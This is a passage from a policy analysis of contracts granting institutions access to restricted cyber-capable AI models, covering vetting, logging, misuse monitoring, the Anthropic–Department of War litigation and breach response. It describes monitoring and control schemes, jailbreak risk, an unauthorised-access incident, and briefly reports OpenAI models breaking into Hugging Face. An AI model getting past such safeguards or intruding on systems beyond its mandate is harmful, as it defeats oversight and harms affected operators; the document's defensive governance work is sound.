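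Legal powers raise another doubt. A police force with a warrant to search a suspect's computer has a judge's authority but not the owner's. OpenAI's policy forbids compromising a system "without proper authorization", which leaves it unclear whether a warrant is enough. The agreement can settle both points:

> Before each test, the Institution will hold written permission from the operator of each system in scope, including any cloud host. The permission will list the addresses, the methods allowed, and the start and end dates. A warrant or statutory power does not replace this permission unless Annex B says so.

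Some large cloud hosts publish standing rules that allow customers to test their own systems, so an institution using one of these hosts may only need to keep a dated copy of the rules. The end date of a permission matters because permission for a week in May does not cover an automated scan still running in August.

### Named users and projects

Limiting access reduces the number of people who can misuse the model or lose their access keys. OpenAI approves a particular organisation, workspace or project, and an administrator must then turn on the looser safeguards for approved users or projects. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest specialised model, needs separate approval, and customers that reach it through their own software must connect from approved network addresses.

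A key issued to a project does not identify the person using it, so after an incident the institution may be unable to tell who gave the instruction. This can happen without anyone intending harm. An analyst going off shift may give the key to a colleague so that a test can finish, or a nightly scan may run for months under the name of somebody who has left.

The agreement should tie each access key to one named person, or to one automated process with a named owner, and require the institution to cancel the key within a working day of that person leaving the project. It should also make the list of authorised users easy to change, because staff who wait two weeks for approval will share keys. The institution could add trained staff by notifying the developer, and in an emergency could give notice up to 24 hours after adding them. If the list were hard to change, Anthropic's limit of 25 users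 for its highest tier could be awkward for an agency that works in three shifts.

### Onward supply

OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell access, pass requests through for others or build the service into products for outsiders. These rules cover access to the model but do not clearly cover its output. For example, an agency that finds a flaw in a hospital's system might send the hospital working attack code as proof. If the hospital forwards the code to its software supplier, and the supplier forwards it to a contractor, four organisations will hold it without anyone having shared access to the model.

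Anthropic's commercial terms let customers build products on the model for their own users and forbid only resale without approval. Those terms suit ordinary business software, but an agreement for a restricted model must state that it overrides them.

Banning all sharing of output would defeat the purpose of access, since a repair is useful only if it reaches the people who run the faulty system. The clause should therefore treat dangerous output more strictly:

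> The Institution may share repairs and descriptions of a flaw with anyone who needs them to protect a system. It may share working attack code only with the operator or maker of the affected system, who must first agree in writing not to pass it on. Outside the Institution, only the contractors named in Annex C may use the Model.

An agency with a standing duty to share technical findings with partner agencies abroad should raise that duty before signing and list the partners.

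### Human approval

A model working as an agent can run hundreds of commands without a person reading any of them. Human approval is meant to prevent irreversible actions, such as deleting a hospital's live records. The Daybreak help page sets no approval rule. Anthropic's commercial terms leave the customer to decide where human review is appropriate before using or sharing output, which makes more sense for a written report than for a command the model carries out itself.

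Approval rules usually fail through tiredness. A supervisor who has to approve 300 commands in an afternoon will stop reading them. Another may approve "the test" at nine in the morning and assume that this covers everything until evening. The clause should therefore apply to only a few actions:

> A trained person who did not start the task must approve each of these actions after seeing the target and the command: running attack code against a live system; changing or deleting data on a live system; and creating or using login credentials. Each approval lapses after one hour.

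The institution can make the rule much harder to ignore by withholding the necessary permissions from the model until somebody approves. During an intrusion, though, waiting for a supervisor could do more harm than a mistake would. The parties can agree in advance on reversible steps that need no approval, such as disconnecting an infected laptop from the network.

### Vulnerabilities the model finds

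Attackers could exploit any flaw the model finds until somebody repairs it. Anthropic's commercial terms treat output as the customer's confidential information, so Anthropic generally cannot warn the maker of the faulty software unless the customer agrees. Neither those terms nor the Daybreak page requires the customer to warn the maker.

A water company that finds a flaw in a pump controller used by 300 other utilities might protect its own pumps and tell nobody, because its purchase contract forbids it to discuss the controller's security. A government agency might keep a flaw secret so that it can use it to gather intelligence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, which also gathers intelligence, and both Britain and the United States have formal procedures for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it for that purpose. Officials who follow such a procedure will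 believe they have acted properly, but a developer that supplied the model to get flaws repaired may feel deceived.

The agreement could require the institution to report each confirmed flaw to the maker, or to the national cyber response team, within five working days. The requirement should cover only confirmed flaws, because a maker that receives 400 unchecked reports may overlook the dangerous one. The institution could publish a flaw after 90 days, a common period among security researchers, unless the maker needs longer. If a government insists on its right to withhold flaws, the agreement should at least set a maximum delay and prevent the government from withholding any flaw that criminals are already exploiting.

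### Listed prohibitions or "all lawful purposes"

These conditions suit a specialised model supplied for a narrow job. A defence ministry that wants a general-purpose model often asks to use it for all lawful purposes and accepts at most a short list of prohibitions.

A list of prohibitions gives both sides definite terms to cite in a dispute, but the developer has to foresee the uses it objects to. Permitting "all lawful purposes" avoids that problem by relying on the law, usually as interpreted by the customer's own lawyers, whose opinions may be secret. The phrase is riskier in an agreement with a foreign institution because it does not specify whose law applies. If a Polish agency may do anything that is lawful in Poland, the Polish parliament can widen the permission without the developer's consent. A use that is lawful in Poland might also be a crime in the country where the target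 computer is located. A developer that accepts the phrase should specify in the contract which legal systems apply, and that their laws apply as they stood on the day of signing.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded the phrase from Anthropic in autumn 2025. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's policy for defence users was looser than its commercial one, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

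Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do with information about Americans. He also considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of declaring the company essential to national security and compelling it to supply the model without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Formal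 designations under two statutes followed on 4 March.

Anthropic could not have enforced its two prohibitions by technical means. It could not see how the Department used the model, and Judge Rita Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". The Department nevertheless feared a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy. Even so, a commander will not accept having to phone a supplier during an operation, so the parties should agree on exceptions beforehand and write them into an annex.

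### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts, because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a designation under the second statute. The wording of the two statutes differs in ways that may have mattered:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
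| Ruling | Unlawful (California, 27 August) | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, 25 September) |

In California, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statutory definition. The Department had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin's ruling left the Department free to buy from other suppliers.

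In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit took a different view by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Lin had given both points much less weight. One refusal in 2025 involved a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model, and Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the military operation.

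The judges disagreed mainly about intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as looking at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop hostile acts carried out by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions the Department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares that worry.

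The majority has a point about the text, since Congress wrote "any person" in the newer statute and "an adversary" in the older one. But the dissent is more persuasive on "manipulate", which comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering. A supplier that openly states its conditions before signing is doing something very different.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the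 full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed against an earlier, temporary injunction, but the parties had the appeal put on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Unless a higher court intervenes, the Department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under § 4713, but Lin's judgment bars the wider boycott. Allied governments are not directly affected, but the Department can forbid a British defence company with a Pentagon contract to use Claude for that work, even if the British government accepts Anthropic's conditions.

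### OpenAI's agreement and the proposed procurement clause

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It has published only excerpts of the contract. They accept "all lawful purposes" and then add limits, many of which refer to existing law. For example, the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. This limit is weaker because the Department writes its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. In March, after criticism, the parties added a sentence prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

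OpenAI also kept technical control that Anthropic lacked. It supplies the model only through the cloud, runs its own safeguards and involves security-cleared staff. In an internal memo, Amodei called the reported safeguards "safety theater". That seems too harsh if OpenAI can block requests, although outsiders cannot judge this from excerpts. The arrangement fits poorly with the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, because a supplier that can make a model refuse during an operation has more power over the user than one that holds only a written promise. The main difference is that the Department agreed to OpenAI's safeguards.

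The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many US agencies, went further in a clause it proposed in March 2026. The draft would give agencies an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, and it would override the supplier's commercial terms. The system could not refuse requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Resellers would be responsible for the developer's compliance.

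Taken literally, the draft conflicts with trusted access. A developer's decision to withhold attack code from users it has not vetted is a discretionary policy, so an agency could argue that any of its staff were entitled to the code. Anyone selling a restricted model to a US agency should check whether the final contract contains this clause and, if so, ask for an exception for vetting and security safeguards. An allied ministry that copies the clause should expect developers to withhold their most dangerous models.

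### Should a private supplier limit a lawful government?

The government's best argument is that it needs suppliers it can rely on during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who filed a brief for the Department, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). There is also a democratic argument that a company's chief executive should not decide how an army fights, because voters can remove a government and judges can restrain it, but neither chose the executive for that role.

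On the other hand, the supplier usually knows more than the buyer about what its model gets wrong. A manufacturer can warn an air force not to fly a plane above a certain speed without usurping its authority. The law can also lag years behind a technology, and a government that interprets its own powers in secret may face no real check in the meantime. A supplier that objects to a use can refuse to take part, just as the government can refuse to buy.

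These arguments apply differently to Anthropic's prohibitions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The objection to autonomous weapons was largely about reliability, so tests could eventually settle it. A contract could prohibit that use until a joint evaluation shows that the model meets an agreed error rate. The objection to mass surveillance would get stronger as the model improved, so no test can settle it. If the parties can't agree on whether to allow that use, they can't work together.

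A private supplier should be free to limit how a lawful government uses its model if it states the limits before signing and cannot add to them during the contract without the government's agreement. The government can then plan around the limits or buy elsewhere. The dated copy of the usage policy would answer much of Swingle's concern about new red lines. The case for Anthropic's position would be much weaker if no other company could supply a comparable model, but Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors to choose from.

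### What allies accept when they buy American arms

An allied ministry may object that restrictions on use offend its sovereignty. But many allies already accept such restrictions when they buy weapons through Foreign Military Sales, the programme in which the US government buys equipment from manufacturers and sells it to other governments. The standard terms include promises about use, transfer, inspection and risk:

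| Subject | What the buyer accepts for arms | What differs for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| End use | Use only for listed purposes, such as legitimate self-defence and internal security | The purposes must be much narrower, because nearly identical requests can serve defence or attack |
| Transfer | No transfer outside the buyer's government without US consent | People can copy dangerous output without transferring the model |
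| Inspection | US officials may check the equipment and count the most sensitive items by serial number | There is nothing to count, so checking depends on records of use |
| Risk | The buyer indemnifies the US government and assumes much of the risk of loss | The developer sells for profit and can change the model after signing |

The United States enforces these promises. Denmark and the Netherlands needed its consent in 2023 before they could give F-16 fighters to Ukraine. Congress cut off arms to Turkey in 1975 because Turkey had used American weapons to invade Cyprus.

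The rule on transfer is the easiest to borrow, at least for access to the model and for attack code. The rule on inspection is harder to borrow because an agency's prompts may reveal which systems it is worried about, whereas an army can show an American officer its missiles without revealing its plans.

The assumption of risk is the worst fit. The standard terms justify the buyer's indemnity on the ground that the US government makes no profit on the equipment it supplies. A developer cannot say that about a commercial service, although it has a better case when it gives access away. The developer also keeps control of a hosted model, whereas the buyer of a missile takes control of a finished object. An update in June can introduce a fault that nobody could have found when a ministry signed the contract in January. An institution should assume, at most, the risks of the version it has tested.

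Arms buyers also make their promises to the US government, which can withhold spare parts and future sales from a buyer that breaks them. A developer can cut off a hosted model much faster, but it has no comparable standing with a foreign ministry. Licensed private arms sales are a closer parallel. For the most sensitive equipment, the foreign buyer signs a certificate promising not to re-export or misuse the goods, and the US government can require the buyer's government to sign too. An allied ministry could sign a similar certificate, attached to the access agreement, that covers only what the model may be used for and whether it may be supplied to others. The detailed conditions would stay in the contract with the developer.

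## Checking that the conditions are kept

A developer can learn how an agency has used a hosted model only from records of who signed in, what they asked and what the model did. A drafter therefore needs to know who will hold the evidence for each check.

### Vetting and security requirements

The developer holds most of the evidence from vetting, whichever route the institution uses. OpenAI may ask applicants about their security capabilities, their planned work and the workspace they will use. The person who submits the application must also verify their identity with an official document. The terms in OpenAI's *Zatražite Pouzdani pristup za kibernetičku sigurnost*, the Croatian version of the application form, make it a material breach to give a false answer or to fail to report that an answer has become out of date. Customers that reach the model through Amazon accept the same terms.

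An honest institution is more likely to break the duty to update its answers than to give false ones. A power company might correctly write in March that only its own staff will use the model, then hire a testing firm in June. If it doesn't tell OpenAI, it is in breach, even though nobody lied. The company should assign someone to reread the form every few months.

Vetting reveals little about how well an institution will protect its access, so developers add security requirements. Members of OpenAI's programme must sign in with hardware-backed passkeys, according to SecurityBrief UK. These are digital keys stored on a physical device, so a thief cannot steal one by tricking someone into typing it. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about ChatGPT’s new Advanced Account Security features* reports that organisations can instead show that their own sign-in system resists such tricks.

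The institution holds most of the evidence about its own security, such as whether it encrypts its laptops and closes the accounts of people who leave. The agreement should therefore specify what proof the institution will send and how often. A yearly report from a security assessor is much better proof than a ticked box on a form.

### Limits on each account

After approval, the developer can restrict which people and machines can access the model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends that customers attach a separate identifier to each user's requests. If OpenAI's automated systems detect suspicious activity, it may then suspend only that user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation, so an agency with 40 analysts could lose access to the model during an intrusion because one analyst's scan looked suspicious.

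The identifier can be a code such as "user 17", and the agency can keep the list of names. OpenAI can then link a suspicious request to one person without learning who that person is. This suits an agency whose staff work in secret, if the agency keeps the list up to date and promises to consult it when the developer asks.

OpenAI requires a limit on network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber. This stops a thief from using a copied key on a computer outside the institution's network, but it does not stop a dishonest employee or an intruder already inside the network.

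Some limits can be checked only against the institution's records. If an agreement restricts use to citizens of particular countries, the institution has to check its personnel files, and the developer has to trust the result or send an auditor.

On Microsoft's platform, two companies may hold different parts of the evidence. According to Microsoft Learn, in May Microsoft managed identity and billing for Anthropic's models, while Anthropic ran the models and processed the prompts. After an incident, Microsoft could identify the account and Anthropic could find its prompts. The agreement should require both companies to record a shared reference number for each request so that their records can be matched.

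### Logs and Anthropic's "Covered Models" clause

Logs of prompts and outputs are usually the best evidence of misuse, because a permitted test and a criminal attack may differ only in the target. They are also the records an agency least wants to share. A national cybersecurity agency's prompts could reveal unrepaired flaws in dozens of hospitals. A foreign company that stores those prompts might lose them to an intruder or have to give them to its own government. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls abroad.

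Businesses worry about data retention too. Microsoft reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5, even though it sells access to the model, while its legal and compliance teams reviewed the data handling (TechRadar, *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*).

Zero data retention protects the agency's secrets but leaves the developer with almost no record of how its model is used. The developer can still check each request as it arrives, but Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that this is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and the use of stolen credentials is hard to spot without comparing it with the customer's normal use.

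Anthropic's Service Specific Terms allow it to designate certain models as "Covered Models". The customer agrees that Anthropic may retain and review its inputs, outputs and other usage data for those models. The clause expressly overrides any earlier promise of zero data retention. An agency that negotiated such a promise in January would have found in June that it did not apply to Mythos 5. To avoid this, the signed agreement must state that it overrides the Service Specific Terms, which otherwise take precedence in any conflict.

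Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists every Fable and Mythos model released since June, including Mythos 5.2. Anthropic retains prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for internal work, but the offer does not name the Mythos models. An institution that wants zero retention for Mythos will need a separate written exemption.

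Anthropic also restricts its own staff. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nobody at the company can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Eligible customers can get audit logs of this access and hold the encryption keys themselves. An allied agency should ask for both, because otherwise it has to trust Anthropic just as Anthropic would have to trust the agency under zero retention.

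### What the cloud hosts keep

The "Covered Models" clause also applies when the customer reaches the model through a cloud host. Anthropic processes the usage data on the customer's behalf, and the customer must confirm this to the host. The hosts' documents describe a more complicated arrangement than the clause alone, which suggests that Anthropic receives an agency's prompts whichever host the agency chooses.

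When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out in June, customers of Amazon's Bedrock service had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, according to InfoQ (2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now promises in *Data retention* to keep the content inside its own systems and not to share it with the developer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS retains all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, checks it automatically, and may have its own staff read whatever the check flags.

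Anthropic's terms therefore give it a right to review data that AWS apparently does not pass on. AWS's rules also name only those two Fable models. Anthropic's verification programme treats Bedrock as unable to provide the human review the programme requires, so review by AWS staff is apparently not enough for vetted security work. An institution that plans to use a Mythos model through Bedrock should get both companies to confirm in writing who will see its prompts.

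For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, including the security models, AWS retains only the traffic that an automated classifier has flagged. If the classifier misses an attack, AWS may have no record of it. When Bedrock sends a request to another region for processing, AWS stores the retained content in that region, so a German agency that wants its data to stay in Germany has to turn off cross-region processing.

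The data sharing with Anthropic that Google Cloud required in July is harder to interpret, because Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic examines the data there without copying it, and an agency should ask whether this is the case.

Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* recommends that customers keep at least 30 days of logs themselves. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging for such models off by default, so an institution that never changes the setting may have no logs of its own if someone accuses it of an attack.

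Thirty days is also too short for many disputes. If criminals use an agency's key on 1 March and the bank they attack discovers the intrusion on 15 April, the developer or host may already have deleted the relevant prompts. The agreement should require a longer record:

> The Institution will record every request to the Model and every action the Model takes, with the user's identifier, the time and the target system, and will keep these records for 24 months. If either party learns of a possible breach, both will preserve all relevant records until they agree in writing to release them.

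Victims may have longer than 24 months to sue, which is a reason to keep the records longer, but a bigger archive of an agency's weaknesses is also more attractive to thieves. The institution could delete the prompts after 24 months and keep only the times, users and targets.

### Automated review that keeps prompts secret

Both developers are introducing systems that check for misuse over many requests without showing the content to their staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which works as follows for customers with zero retention:

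1. The customer stores its prompts and the model's responses on infrastructure it controls.
2. Automated systems examine related requests together and look for signs of misuse.
3. If they find any, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to restrict access. The customer can investigate the alert in its own records and choose whether to show OpenAI the content in an appeal.

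OpenAI requires an automated monitoring system for any project that combines GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention. An agency can therefore keep OpenAI's employees from seeing its prompts, but it cannot use the most dangerous model unmonitored.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for a model by notifying a particular customer in writing, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that the automated systems flag. An agency that cannot legally allow this should negotiate a right to stop using the model before that access begins.

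Keeping stored prompts in the agency's own country does not fully solve the secrecy problem either. OpenAI can store content in Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea or the United Kingdom, but does not offer processing confined to those countries. A British agency's prompts may therefore leave Britain briefly while the model answers them, and its account and usage data may leave too.

Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was due to start reaching customers in autumn 2026. Anthropic will let customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Its automated systems will look for misuse and stolen credentials and send any warnings to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer needs staff to handle these warnings. For example, a warning sent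 on Saturday night would be of little use to a water company whose security team is away until Monday.

These systems should work well against compromise, because an institution wants to know when somebody has stolen its key. They are much weaker when the institution's own managers have approved the misuse. Anthropic would send the warning to those managers, and its announcement doesn't describe an equivalent signal to its own staff. OpenAI would at least learn that something serious had happened, but the only detailed evidence would belong to the agency it suspected.

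The agency could promise to show the relevant prompts to a neutral reviewer within five working days of a serious warning. Both sides would choose a reviewer with security clearance in advance, and the reviewer would tell the developer only whether the use was permitted. The agreement could treat the agency's refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, so that the developer would not have to prove what the prompts contained.

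The location of the evidence differs considerably between the three routes:

| Evidence | Direct from the developer | Through a cloud host | On a government's own network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting file | Developer | Developer | Developer and government |
| Sign-ins and network addresses | Developer and institution | Host and institution | Government |
| Prompts and outputs | Developer, or institution if it controls the storage | Host, developer or institution, depending on the platform | Government |
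| Automated warnings | Developer, institution or both | Host, developer or institution | Government, if it runs the checks |

### Classified and disconnected networks

Once a model is installed on a government's own network, the developer may see nothing of its use, as happened when Anthropic supplied the Department of War. If the network has no outside connection, neither developer's new monitoring system can send reports to that developer's staff.

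The developer can still test the model before delivery and record which version it supplied. After delivery, the developer depends on checks inside the government. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that the process that proposes an AI agent's action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. The same principle makes sense for an agency. The analysts who use the model should not control its log, and the office that does should report to someone other than the analysts' manager.

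The agency can also make its log hard to falsify without revealing it. The computer that runs the model calculates a short code, called a hash, from each log entry and the previous hash. If someone changes an entry, its hash and every later hash change too. Once a week, the agency sends the developer the latest hash, which discloses nothing about the content. If a dispute arises a year later, an examiner with clearance recalculates the hashes from the agency's log. If the result matches the hash the developer received, nobody has altered the entries it covers since the agency sent it.

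This method cannot show that the agency logged everything. The examiner should therefore compare the log with records that are hard to avoid creating, such as those of how long the processors ran. A named official could also certify each year that the agency has kept to the agreed uses, and the developer could withhold the next version until it receives the certificate. A false certificate would be easier to punish than a vague failure of supervision, because one person would have signed it.

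### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026, a few people in a private online group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through the environment of one of Anthropic's contractors. Bloomberg, which broke the story, reported that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model and had used it continuously since, though not for cyberattacks, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, writes that the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

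Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its internal systems. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April, and the group reportedly still had access when the story came out about two weeks later. Neither Quiroz-Gutierrez nor Jungco says when the access ended.

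Vetting the Glasswing partners more strictly would not have helped, because the contractor worked for Anthropic. Tighter limits on accounts and network addresses might have kept the group out. Once the group was in, the check most likely to catch it was to regularly compare the people using the model with those who had permission. The contractor should have done this for its own environment, but the duty to outsiders was mainly Anthropic's, because Anthropic chose the contractor and controlled the model. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests, but does not prove, that journalists noticed the problem before its own monitoring detected it.

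If the same thing happened at an allied institution's contractor, the institution would bear the responsibility under OpenAI's terms. They require a customer to notify OpenAI immediately once it knows of unauthorised use or reasonably suspects it. However, a customer that never looks at its records may never suspect anything. The agreement should therefore include a duty to look:

> Each week, the Institution will compare the accounts that used the Model with its list of authorised users, and will report within 24 hours any account it cannot match. The Developer will make the same comparison for its own staff and contractors, and will tell the Institution of any unauthorised use that could affect it.

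The comparison will not catch a thief using an authorised person's account, because that depends on somebody noticing unusual behaviour. The developer's half of the clause matters because an institution may need the developer's records to clear its name. If somebody had used Mythos Preview to attack a bank in April, people could easily have suspected one of the approved partners. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

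### RUSI's access-risk matrix

An institution has to decide which of these checks deserve the most effort. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, RUSI, 2026) offers a method for the independent organisations that test models. Its matrix rates different kinds of access against eight risks. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, a medium rating means that the access helps significantly, and a low rating means that it contributes only a little.

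Suppose a water company uses a hosted model to look for flaws in its control software and employs an outside testing firm. Its staff can query the model but cannot see or change its weights. The ratings below are RUSI's ratings for query access, and the examples and checks apply them to the company.

| Risk | RUSI rating | What could happen | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | The testing firm trains a copy on the model's answers | Developer watches for unusual volumes of queries |
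| Capability reconstruction | Low | An engineer's queries help a competitor build a similar model | Developer reviews patterns of queries |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Staff cannot alter the model | None |
| Jailbreak | High | An engineer gets past the remaining safeguards | Automated review of use |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Somebody uses the model to attack another utility | Logs that record every target |
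| Accidental exposure | Low | An engineer publishes a transcript that reveals a weakness in the safeguards | Rules for storing transcripts |
| Credential compromise | Medium | A thief steals the testing firm's key | Physical security keys and network limits |
| Access persistence | Medium | The firm's accounts stay open after its contract ends | Automatic expiry |

If the company connects the model to other software, Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of persistence as high, because a hidden way into a connected tool could give an attacker lasting access. If the company received the model's weights, the risk of theft would also be high.

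The ratings reflect the judgment of experts, 39 of whom took part in the project, and the paper calls them indicative. Google supported the work. The matrix was designed for outside evaluators, so it needs adjusting for vetted customers. A jailbreak matters less when the developer has already loosened the safeguards, because a thief with the right key can ask for attack code directly. The water company should therefore probably treat credential compromise as a high risk and spend more on protecting keys than on catching jailbreaks.

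Hurel and colleagues also assign responsibility for each control, giving the technical ones to the developer and making almost all the procedural and contractual ones joint. Joint responsibility is sensible for planning but risky in a contract. If both parties must watch for stolen keys, each can blame the other for missing one. The agreement could instead require the company to check sign-ins daily and the developer to check for unusual requests, so that a court can tell who failed.

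### Outside audits

Most of these checks still rely on the parties to report honestly on themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The commitments behind both dates are voluntary.

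Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six, although both host restricted models. An institution that uses Bedrock cannot assume that the promised audits will examine how AWS stores and reviews its prompts. It should ask AWS for a separate report.

An audit of a developer also reveals little about whether a foreign agency has kept its promises. It mainly helps the agency check the developer's own conduct, such as whether contractors' accounts are under control and whether staff open customers' prompts only for permitted reasons. The agency should ask for the auditor's findings on these points, because a general certificate may not cover them.

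The agency needs its own auditor, who could come from the national audit office or a private firm with security clearance. The auditor could choose sessions at random from the log, check each target against the list of permitted systems, and tell the developer only how many sessions were improper. If 5% of sessions were improper, a sample of 50 would include at least one about 92% of the time. If only 1% were improper, the chance would fall to about 39%, and raising it to 95% would take roughly 300 sessions. Sampling is therefore good at finding frequent misuse but will usually miss a single attack, which automated review has a better chance of catching.

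## Acting on a breach: notice, suspension and termination

Finding a possible breach helps only if the parties then act on it. On the first night they often can't tell whether they are dealing with a thief, a dishonest employee or a legitimate test that somebody forgot to register. The agreement should let them act on suspicion, in small steps that they can reverse, and settle the question of fault later. A workable timetable might look like this:

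| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Block the affected account | Whoever can do it fastest | At once |
| Preserve evidence | Both parties, the host provider and contractors | At once |
| Notify the other party | Whoever first suspects a breach | 24 hours |
| Investigate | Institution, then a neutral reviewer if needed | 10 working days |
| Notify victims | Institution, or the developer if it does not | 72 hours after identifying them |
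| Correct the breach or end the agreement | Institution or developer | 30 days, or at once for the worst breaches |

### Notice and evidence

Under its commercial terms, Anthropic expects customers to tell it "promptly" if they believe their account has been compromised. A fixed number of hours is better, because "promptly" is easy to dispute afterwards. The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity already generally gives European hospitals and grid operators 24 hours to warn the national authorities of a significant incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report. If the access agreement uses the same deadlines, staff won't have to remember a separate set.

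The notice period should start when the institution reasonably suspects a breach, because an institution that would rather not report one can take weeks to confirm it. The first notice can then give only the account, the time and what the institution has already blocked. It should state that it is not an admission of liability, or the institution's lawyers will delay it while they check every word.

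Under Anthropic's terms, a party that reports a third party's claim late loses its indemnity if the delay seriously harmed the defence.

The host provider and the testing firm did not sign the access agreement, so the institution needs a separate promise from them to preserve their records. It should also settle in advance who may see which records. A model's transcript can reveal both an agency's targets and a victim's weaknesses, and lawyers could spend a week arguing over access while the intruder is still active. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published by Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic and OpenAI, recommends agreeing on a framework for sharing such evidence ahead of time.

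Parties outside the contract may also require a developer to preserve its records. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to do so, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

### Suspension

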